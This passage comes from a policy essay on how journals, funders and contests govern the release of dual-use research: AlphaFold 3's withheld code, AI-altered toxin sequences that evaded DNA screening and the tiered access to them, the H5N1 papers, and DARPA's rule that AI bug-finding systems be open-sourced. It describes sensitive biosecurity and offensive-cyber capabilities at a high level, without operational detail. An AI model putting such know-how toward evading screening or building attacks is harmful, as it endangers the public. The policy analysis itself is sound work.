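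The restrictions probably protected some of Isomorphic's commercial lead. Drug companies could not use AlphaFold 3 themselves and had to wait four months for a close substitute that allowed commercial work. The value of that lead is uncertain. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who signed the letter, pointed out that a good structure does not by itself produce a drug or show that one is safe.

There is little sign that the delay protected anyone from biological misuse. Part of the model's ability was already public through the AlphaFold 3 website, and in the summer of 2024 Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University entered the website's predictions in CASP16, a blind international contest for structure prediction. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found that AlphaFold 3 beat a basic version of AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, with an average score of 0.53 against 0.46, but that AlphaFold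 2 matched it when researchers generated many more predictions and picked the best. This supports the company's judgement that AlphaFold 3 added little risk, at least for proteins. The contest could not settle the question for small molecules because the website did not offer the ones in the test, so Elofsson had to run the nearest available substitute and fit the real molecule over the result.

Publishing pseudocode instead of code would also have been a poor safeguard if AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous. It held back Baidu for less than four months, while AlQuraishi's group, which started work on a copy in May 2024, did not help release one until October 2025. Groups with a lot of money and computing power reproduced it first, as in Commey's model of delayed access. Several teams also spent months building much the same thing when they could have worked on something new.

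### Excuse or exception

A little over three months before the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared, the University of Washington protein designer David Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church warned against using biosecurity as an excuse for not sharing new methods. They wanted funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage the practice. Baker, who later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with two of AlphaFold's creators, gains when openness is the norm because his laboratory develops open rivals to the model.

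Baker and Church thought the danger should be controlled where DNA is manufactured, since a designed protein does no harm until somebody makes it. Suppliers would screen every order and keep a record of it, encrypted if necessary, which investigators could search in an emergency. Screening alone could miss a newly designed protein, which may resemble nothing on a list of known threats. The records would let investigators trace a new threat to its source, and Baker and Church thought there would probably be time to do so because nobody is likely to make a dangerous agent at the first attempt.

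This is a strong argument for sharing a model like AlphaFold 3, which predicts structures and was not built to design new proteins. It is weaker for more capable design tools until DNA synthesis is controlled. Screening is still largely voluntary, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA. As long as a dangerous order can get through, withholding a method may be the only barrier left.

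Others accept that journals sometimes need to make exceptions for safety, but want them to state a test. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, a signatory's article that ASBMB reprinted, notes that DeepMind never gave biosecurity as its reason, and argues that the company should have said so directly if it was worried. It cites AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model that predicts which genetic mutations cause disease. In 2023, DeepMind published that model's code and predictions but withheld its weights, saying this was to prevent unsafe uses.

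Journals would have a workable test if they adopted the review committee that Navaie proposes for withheld artifacts and also asked whether the published description already reveals what the code would. AlphaFold 3 would have failed this test because its makers had declared the model safe, and the editors would have had to defend the exception on commercial grounds alone. The next section describes a more formal arrangement that Science has since tried for dangerous data.

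Nature could also have required Google DeepMind to show reviewers the code in confidence. This would have posed very little risk to the company, since reviewers already promise secrecy. It would have met the letter's first objection, but it would not have helped scientists who wanted to build on the model.

### What has changed at Nature

The publisher's policy still gives reviewers the right to request code, and its example of an exception is still privacy. The clearest later case is AlphaGenome, a DeepMind model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. DeepMind launched it as an online service in June 2025, and Nature published the paper in January 2026, when the code and weights were also available to researchers. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* again let the company decide whether to supply the weights. Having the code and weights available at publication is an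 improvement on May 2024, though it may reflect Google's plans more than any firmness at the journal.

Other work has moved out of journals. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced a successor to AlphaFold 3 for drug design in a report on its website that gave results but little detail about the method. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes offering the companies' newest systems to trusted partners, including governments and vaccine researchers. Wankowicz and colleagues had said that claims nobody could check belonged on a company website, and Isomorphic published its report there, but rival teams now have no pseudocode to work from.

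Nature's editors had worried about this outcome, which limits what any one journal can achieve by being strict. If Nature alone had insisted on code, DeepMind could have gone to another journal. If the leading journals had all agreed to require it, DeepMind would have had to show its code or give up peer review. Some companies would give up peer review, but readers would at least know that nobody independent had checked the work.

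PLOS Biology's written policy is stricter than Nature's. In February 2026, *Formalizing our commitment to code sharing* announced that the journal's authors must make their code public on publication, unless they have an acceptable exemption, and must give editors and reviewers access to it from submission. Authors may choose their own licence, so AlphaFold 3's code would probably have met the policy on its November terms, but the paper as published in May, without code, would not have.

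### An academic group under the same rule

AlQuraishi accused Nature of a double standard for requiring code from academics but not from companies. The letter cites no academic paper that Nature had rejected for missing code, so the accusation is based on the written rule and on scientists' general experience of it.

If a university laboratory had submitted the same paper and wanted to keep the code for a start-up founded by its professor, the same written rule would have applied, and the editors could have granted the same exception. But Nature's editorial argued that the journal must be flexible to attract research that would otherwise go unreviewed, and that argument would not have applied to the laboratory. Its junior researchers would need the publication to get jobs, so it could hardly threaten to put the work on a website instead. A reviewer who asked for the code would probably have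 got it.

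## AI-designed toxin sequences in Science: restricted data through a third party

Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper without its code, although the developers had never called the code dangerous. By contrast, when Science published a paper on DNA screening in 2025, the authors thought some of their data could help somebody cause harm, and the journal's reviewers wanted to see more of the data. With the journal's agreement, the authors gave the material to a non-profit organisation, which decides who may have it. Biosecurity specialists call this managed access, and applicants must show who they are and why they want the material before they receive it. Science and Nature could have used such an arrangement in 2012, when they had to decide what to do with two papers on bird flu.

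### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories found that the H5N1 bird flu virus could change so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 is often deadly to people but rarely passes between them. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to Nature. The US government had helped fund both projects, so it asked a panel of outside experts, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), for advice. In December 2011 the government announced the board's recommendation that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. The board had never asked for a redaction before and had no power to impose one.

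Hardly anyone wanted to keep the details from everybody. Health officials tracking outbreaks could have used the list of mutations to spot a dangerous strain early, and the journals were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to send full versions to people who needed them. Officials began designing a system but ran into American export controls, which exempt research that anyone may read. Cutting the papers would have removed the exemption, so sending the missing pages to a laboratory abroad could have required a licence. Somebody would also have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified. In February 2012, experts convened by the World Health Organization in Geneva concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

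At the end of March the board read revised versions and reversed its decision, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The missing system was one reason. The revised papers were also clearer about how dangerous the viruses were, and the board now gave more weight to how the mutations could help surveillance. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence for the manuscript.

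In January 2012, 39 of the flu researchers jointly announced a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they extended to about a year. But there was no trusted body to hold the details, so the editors could only publish them to everyone or to no one.

### A gap in the screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order check their customers and compare each requested sequence with those of known toxins and germs. Baker and Church's argument for sharing protein-design methods, described in the last section, relies heavily on this screening. The Paraphrase Project, led by Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, found that AI-altered sequences of dangerous proteins could escape the screening that suppliers used.

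Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, came across the problem in October 2023 while preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. According to *Preventing the next bioweapon* in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, Baker also worked on the first test. At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told the team that it probably shouldn't distribute the report. Baker presumably had this unpublished example in mind when he and Church wrote about the limits of screening three months later.

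| Date | What happened | Who learned of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2023 | Wittmann and Horvitz date their technical report | workshop participants, a few officials and suppliers |
| within about two weeks | the first repair reaches the main screening programs | the programs' makers |
| about July 2024 | the team discloses the flaw and the repair to an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium | its members, now more than 40 organisations in 10 countries |
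| December 2024 | the team posts a preprint with many details left out | everyone |
| 2 October 2025 | Science publishes the paper, with more detail | everyone, except for the restricted files |

The first repair dealt with a single toxin, and the team spent most of the following months testing whether it worked for others. They expanded the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins, mostly under export control, and 10 viral proteins. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* puts the number of altered versions at more than 75,000. Before the repair, some programs flagged hardly any of the versions judged most likely to work like the original protein. Afterwards, the programs caught about 97% of them on average.

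The team borrowed its procedure from software security after consulting Microsoft's own security staff. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* says the team decided to tell anyone who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. Jake Beal, who works on screening software at the defence company RTX, reasoned that there was no point in withholding the information from people who could already reproduce the work. This applies the marginal-risk test from the first section to people instead of releases.

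No other group published the flaw first, but the AI tools were freely available, so one could have found it and published it before the suppliers were ready. If a second group would have needed two years on average to do this, the chance of it happening during the ten months of secrecy was about one in three.

Whoever next finds a weakness in screening programs should have an easier time disclosing it. Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi write in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools* that the programs tend to share weaknesses, because these come from changes in biological knowledge or from errors in public data that all the programs use. A consortium founded in 2024 has since handled reports from the Microsoft team and from a second team, at Ben-Gurion University. It has standard data-sharing agreements and is setting up a permanent working group. The researchers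 who found the shared flaw in commercial language models in 2023 had nothing comparable.

It is still uncertain how dangerous the altered sequences are, because the team made none of the proteins. Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, thought that many of them might be impossible or too difficult to produce in useful quantities. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told the radio reporters that making some would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. Demand for such proteins also seems to be small, since Twist Bioscience, one of the suppliers in the study, has referred fewer than five orders to the police in ten years. These points support fairly light restrictions on access to the data, although the few people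 the restrictions are meant to stop could do a great deal of harm.

### What the reviewers wanted

Repairing the software took much less time than deciding what to publish. Wittmann said on a Microsoft podcast that the team wrote the paper within a month, expanded it within two, and then spent between a year and a half and two years working out what could go into it. Some of the government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts the team consulted said that nobody could build defences without the details, while others said that nobody should ever share information with such severe possible consequences.

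The Tech reports that Science rejected the first submission because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. On the podcast, Horvitz says the team submitted a manuscript that withheld some details and explained why, and that the reviewers asked for some of the more sensitive ones. In both accounts the reviewers wanted more detail, and both may describe the same letter, since journals often reject a paper while inviting the authors to resubmit. But Horvitz doesn't mention a rejection, so the only source for it is The Tech, a student newspaper.

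The reviewers had a strong case, because suppliers and governments would rely on the paper's claim that screening had improved, and nobody could check it without knowing what the programs had missed. A few years earlier, researchers who used AI to design molecules resembling nerve agents had avoided the problem by withholding the structures. Their warning was effective, but other scientists could not examine the structures. At Science, the authors needed an alternative to withholding the data entirely.

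### How the access works

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva-based non-profit that opened in early 2024, after the team had found the flaw, holds the restricted files. The team first asked whether publishing each kind of material would help a wrongdoer who could already use the open tools. This let them restore a lot of material they had left out of the preprint, and they sorted the rest into three tiers.

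| Tier | What it holds | Why the team restricted it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | the altered sequences | having them ready-made might save a wrongdoer some work |
| Middle | the sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | the record would save considerably more |
| Upper | the code | it packages the whole process |

Applicants give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, says the committee starts by assuming that people should get the data and looks for reasons to exclude them. Applicants should not find it hard to qualify if they have a reason for wanting the data and either work at a recognisable institution or can explain why they currently don't. Rejected applicants receive a list of the reasons and can dispute them. The team modelled these checks on those DNA suppliers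 already run on their customers.

Successful applicants then sign an agreement specific to the material they want, which includes a promise not to disclose it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes three long-term provisions. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes, and an endowment from Microsoft's side pays for storage and staff indefinitely. Horvitz took the idea of an endowment from the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford University, which is also endowed. With this funding, access does not depend on the authors staying in their jobs. It would also help meet the NeurIPS condition that a gate must last for many years, but a committee that considers each applicant separately may be slower than NeurIPS wants.

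Whether the access scheme works depends on how many people apply, how many are approved, how long they wait and where they live. Microsoft's accounts date from the month of publication and give none of these figures. Alexanian called the scheme a pilot and asked people who failed to get access to tell IBBIS why. IBBIS could publish a yearly count without revealing anything sensitive, and other journals would need one to judge whether the scheme is worth copying. Very few applications could mean that the data interest few people or that the form puts them off. Approval of every application could mean that only honest people apply or that the committee doesn't check carefully.

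### Who chooses the gatekeeper

The authors chose IBBIS, Science accepted the choice, and the lead authors' side supplied the money. Alexanian, who helped design the access rules, is also an author of the paper. A scientist who suspected a mistake in the study would therefore have to request the evidence from an organisation involved in the study, and appeal any refusal to the same organisation. Nothing suggests that IBBIS would abuse this position, and an endowment gives a donor less hold over the recipient than yearly payments would. Still, the panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for NeurIPS would exclude people with ties to the authors, and IBBIS could adopt the same rule with little difficulty. Science could also have named an independent person to hear appeals.

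Governments are the obvious alternative to a non-profit. In a memo, EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biologists, urges the US government to build managed-access systems for biological data, both to open up collections that are now scattered and to protect the risky parts. A government can check identities and prosecute people who break the rules, which a non-profit cannot. But in 2012, when the US government was meant to control access to the flu data, its own export rules got in the way of sharing the data with foreign scientists. A non-profit in Geneva should find it easier to serve researchers from countries that the US government distrusts.

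### Access for scientists in poorer countries

Judging applicants by whether their institution is recognisable favours people from institutions the committee already knows. Unequal access has long been a problem in flu research. Indonesia stopped sharing H5N1 samples with the World Health Organization in 2007 because companies abroad were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Scientists in countries with outbreaks have less reason to contribute data if they expect to be shut out of the results.

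In *Science* in February 2026, more than 100 researchers endorsed restrictions on a narrow range of new pathogen data and wanted governments to ensure that the rules do not exclude scientists from less wealthy institutions or nations, Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reported. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the NTI, the non-profit that helped set up IBBIS, proposes tiers of access based on risk, with criteria for legitimate users and methods for verifying them.

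CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, has had to think about this in detail because it is building an AI platform for health officials and vaccine makers around the world to use in emergencies. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, want CEPI to set clear, objective criteria in advance. Participants at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 asked for a slightly different approach, in which judgements about who is trustworthy depend on local context and representative bodies oversee them. The two are hard to combine because a fixed list of criteria is predictable and hard to bend, but will probably exclude a competent provincial laboratory with no web page. A committee that considers context can admit that laboratory, but its own preferences can also influence its decisions. IBBIS's rule, which allows unaffiliated applicants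 to explain themselves, is closer to the context-based approach. It would be easier to trust if the committee had members from the regions where applicants are likely to have the most to explain.

Checking a person's identity is also easier than checking their purpose. *BioTIER* (2026), which describes a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biological questions, lists credential sharing, forged identities, uneven supervision at institutions and the difficulty of verifying intent as problems. A committee can confirm that a person works at a university, but it mostly has to trust their stated purpose.

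### Leaks and rebuilt data

Any approved user who receives a copy could leak it. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the files in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with ten users and 63% with a hundred, by the same formula as the unilateralist's curse. Wide and fair access therefore makes the files harder to keep secret. An agreement lets IBBIS hold a user responsible for a leak, but IBBIS still can't get the files back.

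One remedy is to stop giving out copies of the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) recommends trusted research environments, which already protect medical records in several countries. Approved users run their code on a secure machine that holds the data, and may take away only results that somebody has checked. This would suit a supplier testing a new screening program against the restricted sequences, provided it was willing to run its confidential software on another organisation's computer. It would be less suitable for a biologist who wanted to study the sequences closely.

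Someone could also produce similar data without asking IBBIS. The team knew this, having judged that a well-equipped expert could repeat the original experiment in hours. The restriction therefore mainly stops people without that expertise, and it will stop fewer of them as AI tools become easier to use. If a comparable dataset becomes public, restricting the original protects very little and still obstructs honest researchers. Because the arrangement allows material to be declassified, the committee ought to review the tiers whenever that happens.

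### Whether it suits machine learning

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience said on the podcast that the AI tools in the study were already two years old when it came out, and he wanted somebody to repeat the exercise every six months. That would be impossible if each round took two years to clear for publication. Wittmann hopes that other teams will need less time now that they have an example to follow. This seems reasonable, since much of the delay came from inventing the procedure, but they would still have to sort their own material into tiers and persuade a journal.

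Speed matters for users too. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers this question in relation to proposals for restricting pathogen data. In January 2020, Chinese scientists released the virus's genome, and the American company Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. By that standard, an access process that took a week to answer each request would have been slow. Any scheme for restricting pathogen data needs a way to provide access quickly in an outbreak. That need is much less pressing for the IBBIS files, which concern known toxins and a past version of the screening software.

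The number of papers is a bigger obstacle. A committee can carefully review one paper in Science, but the leading AI conferences each accept thousands of papers a year. If only one in a hundred needed restricted files, experts would have dozens of new collections to sort after every conference, while still handling access requests for all the earlier ones.

Some AI researchers are already trying smaller versions. Zhu and colleagues redact the dangerous prompts in their BioDisclose benchmark but offer the originals case by case for auditing, replication or defensive research. Applicants describe their purpose, institution and data safeguards, and promise not to pass the material on or use it to make a model more capable. They may receive only the part they need. The terms resemble IBBIS's, but the release plan does not name an outside gatekeeper or funding source, so access could lapse when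 the researchers move on to other work.

The scheme fits trained models worst, because a committee can control access to sequences kept on a secure machine but not to a model whose weights are public. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) treats managed access as one of several layers of defence, alongside screening DNA orders, watching for misuse and tracing attacks. Developers who keep their weights private can control access to the model itself in a similar way, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their tools for finding software flaws.

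### After the first paper

Horvitz believes Science was the first leading journal to endorse tiered access to hazardous information, and Microsoft presents the arrangement as a template for chemistry and other fields. It is unclear whether any other leading journal has followed. Managed access has spread faster among makers of biological AI tools, and Carter and Olsen report that drug-development projects and developers of general AI models that assist scientists are adopting it. Alexanian said IBBIS was already talking to other people with hazardous data about using the same process.

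A second journal would not need to design its own access system. If Nature and Science both accepted files that IBBIS held under the same tiers, an applicant approved for one dataset would not have to prove their identity again for the next. Both journals would need to pay for the system, though. Microsoft could afford to endow a gatekeeper for a single paper, but a university laboratory with the same kind of data could not.

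## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge: prize money tied to open-source release

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025. Teams competed to build cyber reasoning systems, programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Every team that reached the final had to release its system as open source, and teams agreed to this before they had finished building anything. The toxin researchers could hand their files to a gatekeeper because they had not already promised them to the public.

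### What the finalists agreed to

The contest focused on open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers write much of it, and power grids, hospitals and telephone networks depend on it. DARPA planned to award $29.5 million: up to seven small businesses would each receive $1 million at the start, seven semifinal winners would each receive $2 million, and the top three teams in the final would receive $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

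Under DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), a team that took a semifinal prize and a place in the final agreed to publish both its semifinal and its final system within two weeks of the final. Each system needed a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source. Such licences may not limit what people use the software for, so a team could not add a clause against using its system for attacks.

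The condition covered all the code and models a team made for the contest, but not commercial products its system relied on or anything the team had owned before the contest began. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) also required teams to publish the weights of any model they trained themselves, but let them keep the training data private if the organisers had access to it.

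A team that refused to open-source its system faced disqualification, and DARPA could then publish the system anyway, since finalists had to give the agency their source code. Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office behind the contest, said on the agency's podcast, DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), that "all of the teams, to get their money, have to open source their technology".

The clause makes no exception for a system that turns out to be dangerous and provides for no review before release. USENIX authors can argue that an artifact is too risky to share, but finalists had nobody to make that case to. A team's last real chance to keep its work private was to turn down $2 million after the semifinal in August 2024, before it knew what its final system would be able to do.

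The strictness had one advantage. No finalist could present commercial secrecy as caution, which many scientists suspected in the case of AlphaFold 3.

### The August 2025 final

Seven of 42 teams reached the final. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on versions of real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. A system could prove a flaw by submitting an input that crashed the program, and a working repair earned about three times as many points.

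DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Team Atlanta, which drew on Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, came first. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second, and Theori, a group of American and South Korean researchers, came third. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier.

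They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA initially counted 18 of these, 11 with repairs. Finalists and organisers later jointly reviewed the contest's records, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) raised the count in *SoK* to 25 flaws in 10 projects, 12 with repairs.

DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of $152 per task. DARPA counted every successful submission as a task, whether it was a crash, a repair or a correct judgement on someone else's bug report. The seven teams spent a total of about $359,000, or roughly $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. The $6,600 figure overstates the cost of running one system, because the teams often searched for the same flaws, but $152 per flaw would still be too low a budget for a maintainer.

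Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori and the university team Shellphish released their systems the same day. In his slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Andrew Carney scheduled the fifth release for 10 August and the last two for 24 August. By 22 September, DARPA reported that all seven systems had been released.

### The case for openness and the missing objection

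DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, argued that repairing software by hand is slow, expensive and dependent on a small workforce, while attackers are already using AI. Releasing the systems gave defenders immediate access to them. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits said on a podcast that defenders have to protect everything all the time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once, so cheap automation should favor defenders. His company also published a version of its system that runs on a laptop.

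Cheap automation may not favour defenders for long. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, warns that the most powerful AI is becoming more expensive to run. Defenders may then not be able to afford to check all their software, while attackers can still afford to check part of it.

A more basic objection is that an attacker can use the half of the system that finds flaws and ignore the half that repairs them. The repair half was also weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested two general-purpose AI repair programs on the planted flaws. Experts read the repairs that passed every automatic check and found 38% to 46% of them wrong. The more accurate contest systems still got 16% to 21% wrong.

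Hardly anyone publicly raised the possibility of misuse while the rule could still have been changed. ITPro Today's *Hackers Race To Win Millions in Contest To Thwart Cyberattacks With AI* (2024), which reprints a Washington Post feature, describes the release rule and its purpose but doesn't mention misuse. The subject also didn't come up when Carney discussed the contest at length on *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which advised the organisers.

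Zhang and colleagues give the clearest statement of the risk in an ethics section they wrote after the systems were public. They mention that someone could adapt the systems to write attacks automatically, or use the paper's comparison of techniques to build better attack tools. They answer that the systems also repair flaws, and that defenders benefit if they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Their answer depends on maintainers running the tools.

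### Secret flaws and public tools

DARPA did treat the real flaws as sensitive. The organisers reported them privately to the maintainers under the usual 90-day embargo. They also planned to hold back the contest's data until October, subject to those reports.

According to Zhang and colleagues, reporting of the flaws began only shortly after the final, and four of the systems that had found them were public on 8 August. Anyone who ran these systems on the same projects might have found the same flaws while the maintainers were still fixing them. DARPA could have given the systems to maintainers first and to everyone else after 90 days, but its two-week deadline for release ruled that out.

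The systems were at least difficult to run. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported that more than half a year after the final, all seven were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". Each relied on a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down, and the winner, Atlantis, needed more than 20 rented machines. "Largely unusable" is a little strong, since four of the teams had published a version or instructions for running their system locally. Several of the researchers belong to Team Atlanta and were presenting their own remedy, a common framework in which the systems can run on one machine.

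They needed between one and about four working days to move each of three parts of Atlantis into the framework. They then ran it on eight open-source projects, with a limit of 24 hours and $50 of AI use for each, and found 10 previously unknown flaws, three of them severe. Skilled attackers could probably have done the same work, though they would not have known the code as well. A volunteer maintainer with a day job probably could not, so the awkward packaging probably delayed defenders longer than capable attackers, much as in Commey's model of delayed access.

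### Who has used the systems since

There seems to be no public record of an attack that used one of the seven systems. This is weak reassurance, because attackers rarely reveal how they found a flaw.

DARPA and its partner agency for health research added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that applied their technology to important software, paid in $10,000 steps up to $200,000 per team. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database program SQLite, and the government had paid out $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw. Not every report from the contest itself was useful. OpenSSF found that some concerned behaviour the project had never promised to prevent, and that in other cases the code had changed before engineers could reproduce the problem.

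These results are stronger evidence for the value of the prize money than for that of the release rule. The teams found the 83 flaws with their own systems and could have done so without releasing the code. Openness mattered more for research. Zhang and colleagues could read all seven programs, and they found that several teams had scored badly because their systems crashed or had the wrong settings. Someone who saw only the scores might have blamed the teams' methods.

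### The opposite terms eight months later

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 worth of AI use to the finalists in DARPA's contest, and Microsoft had advised the organisers.

| | The seven contest systems | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | code that directs AI models, mostly other companies' | the model itself |
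| What it can produce | an input that crashes a program, and a repair | working attacks, as well as flaws and repairs |
| Who could use it at first | anyone | about 50 organisations |
| When its owner or funder set the terms | before the systems existed | after testing the model |

Mythos's greater ability justifies most of the difference between how it and the contest systems were treated. A crash shows that a flaw exists, but using the flaw to take control of a computer is a separate and usually harder job, which Mythos could often do. Older tools could also find much of what the contest systems found. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws using only fuzzing, a long-established technique that bombards a program with altered inputs until it fails. Publishing the contest systems therefore added some risk, but less than publishing Mythos would have.

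The contest teams also did not release the AI models that were the most capable part of their systems. About 94% of their spending on models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which kept the models on their own servers, where they can refuse requests or close accounts. DARPA's exemption for commercial products therefore left an important safeguard in place, intentionally or not.

That safeguard will weaken as open-weight models improve. A user of Chin and colleagues' framework can switch to a model on their own machines by editing a settings file, so a published system can become more powerful without further work by its makers. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that the scarcity of experts used to limit how many targets an attacker could hit with sophisticated attacks, and that AI agents remove this limit.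 But Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to need less elaborate code around them. If so, the 2025 systems may add little to a much better model.

Under DARPA's rule, a finalist that built something as capable as Mythos would still have had two weeks to publish it. The outcome was defensible mainly because the finalists' systems turned out to be fairly modest, which DARPA could not have known when it wrote the rule.

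DARPA controlled its contest and Anthropic controlled its model, and no public body was responsible for comparing the two cases. In the spring of 2026, the White House pressed Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, but by then the contest systems had been public for months. The US government had thus paid for the open-source release of one set of tools and then argued for a narrow release of another, without a common test for deciding how widely each should be released.

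DARPA could have fixed its part of the problem without a new institution, because it had reserved the right to change the rules before and during the contest. Open release could have remained the default, while a small independent panel tested each finalist's system and postponed publication of any that could write working attacks. Maintainers would have received those systems in the meantime. Only the panel should have been able to order a delay, so that a team with a product to sell could not use danger as an excuse to delay release. If Anthropic and OpenAI had used the same test for their models, systems with similar abilities would have faced similar restrictions, whoever funded them.

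The clause would matter more in a successor contest. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate track for open models, because volunteers could run them cheaply and adapt them. The 2025 scoring guide already required teams to publish the weights of any model they had trained. If the organisers kept that rule and added the track, they would be paying teams to train models that find security flaws and requiring them to publish the weights within two weeks, without anyone first checking how well the models could carry out attacks.

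## Public research grants: sharing rules at the NIH and in Horizon Europe

DARPA's finalists could not back out of the release rule once they had taken the prize money, but holders of ordinary research grants have more freedom. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, and Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, both set sharing terms before the work begins but let researchers argue for withholding data. The NIH has long restricted access to private data about people, but it offers much less help to teams whose data or models could help somebody cause harm.

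### What a grant obliges researchers to share

Open access to a paper lets anyone read it for free, but it gives readers no right to the data, code or model behind the paper. Funders cover those in separate rules or leave them to journals.

The NIH's current public access policy took effect in July 2025. According to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to NIH rules, authors must send each manuscript to PubMed Central, a free online archive, as soon as a journal accepts it, and anyone can read it there from the day of publication. Previously, authors could delay public access by up to 12 months. Because the requirement applies only once a journal accepts a paper, a team that thinks a result is dangerous can still put off submitting the paper.

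The NIH's Data Management and Sharing Policy, in force since January 2023, directs researchers to "maximize the appropriate sharing of scientific data". University of Rochester Medical Center's *Do I need to share all of my data openly?* explains that this does not require sharing data with everyone, because ethical, legal and social considerations may rule that out. Researchers must make data available by the time the related paper is published, or by the end of the grant if the findings are unpublished, so a team cannot keep dangerous data private indefinitely just by not publishing.

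Applicants submit a plan describing what they will share, and since May 2026 NIH (2026) has required them to use a short form made up mostly of yes-or-no questions. Anyone who wants to limit sharing has 300 words to give an ethical, legal or technical reason. That is plenty for a team whose consent forms forbid sharing, but not much for one that has to explain how its data could help somebody alter a virus. A good explanation of that risk might itself be an information hazard. The new form also has no question about code, although the old one asked which tools or code a reader would need to use the data.

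Horizon Europe's principle for data is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Grant holders can keep data, but not papers, closed to protect the EU's competitive interests or their own legitimate interests, including commercial ones, or to meet privacy, security or other legal duties. They must justify this in a data management plan, due within six months of the project's start.

| | NIH | Horizon Europe |
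|---|---|---|
| Papers | free to read from the day of publication | the same, under a licence that allows reuse |
| Data | due at publication or at the end of the grant | due as soon as possible, on dates set in the plan |
| Code and models | no general duty | no general duty, but authors must identify the tools a reader needs to check the paper |
| Reasons for withholding data | ethical, legal or technical | commercial interests, EU competitiveness, privacy, security, other legal duties |
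| Who judges the reason | NIH staff | the European Commission or its agencies |

Horizon Europe explicitly accepts commercial reasons for withholding data, so a team it funds has little need to present a business interest as a safety concern. This is an advantage over the conference rules described earlier, which accept danger but not profit as a good reason for withholding data. The drawback is that the public pays for some data that it never sees.

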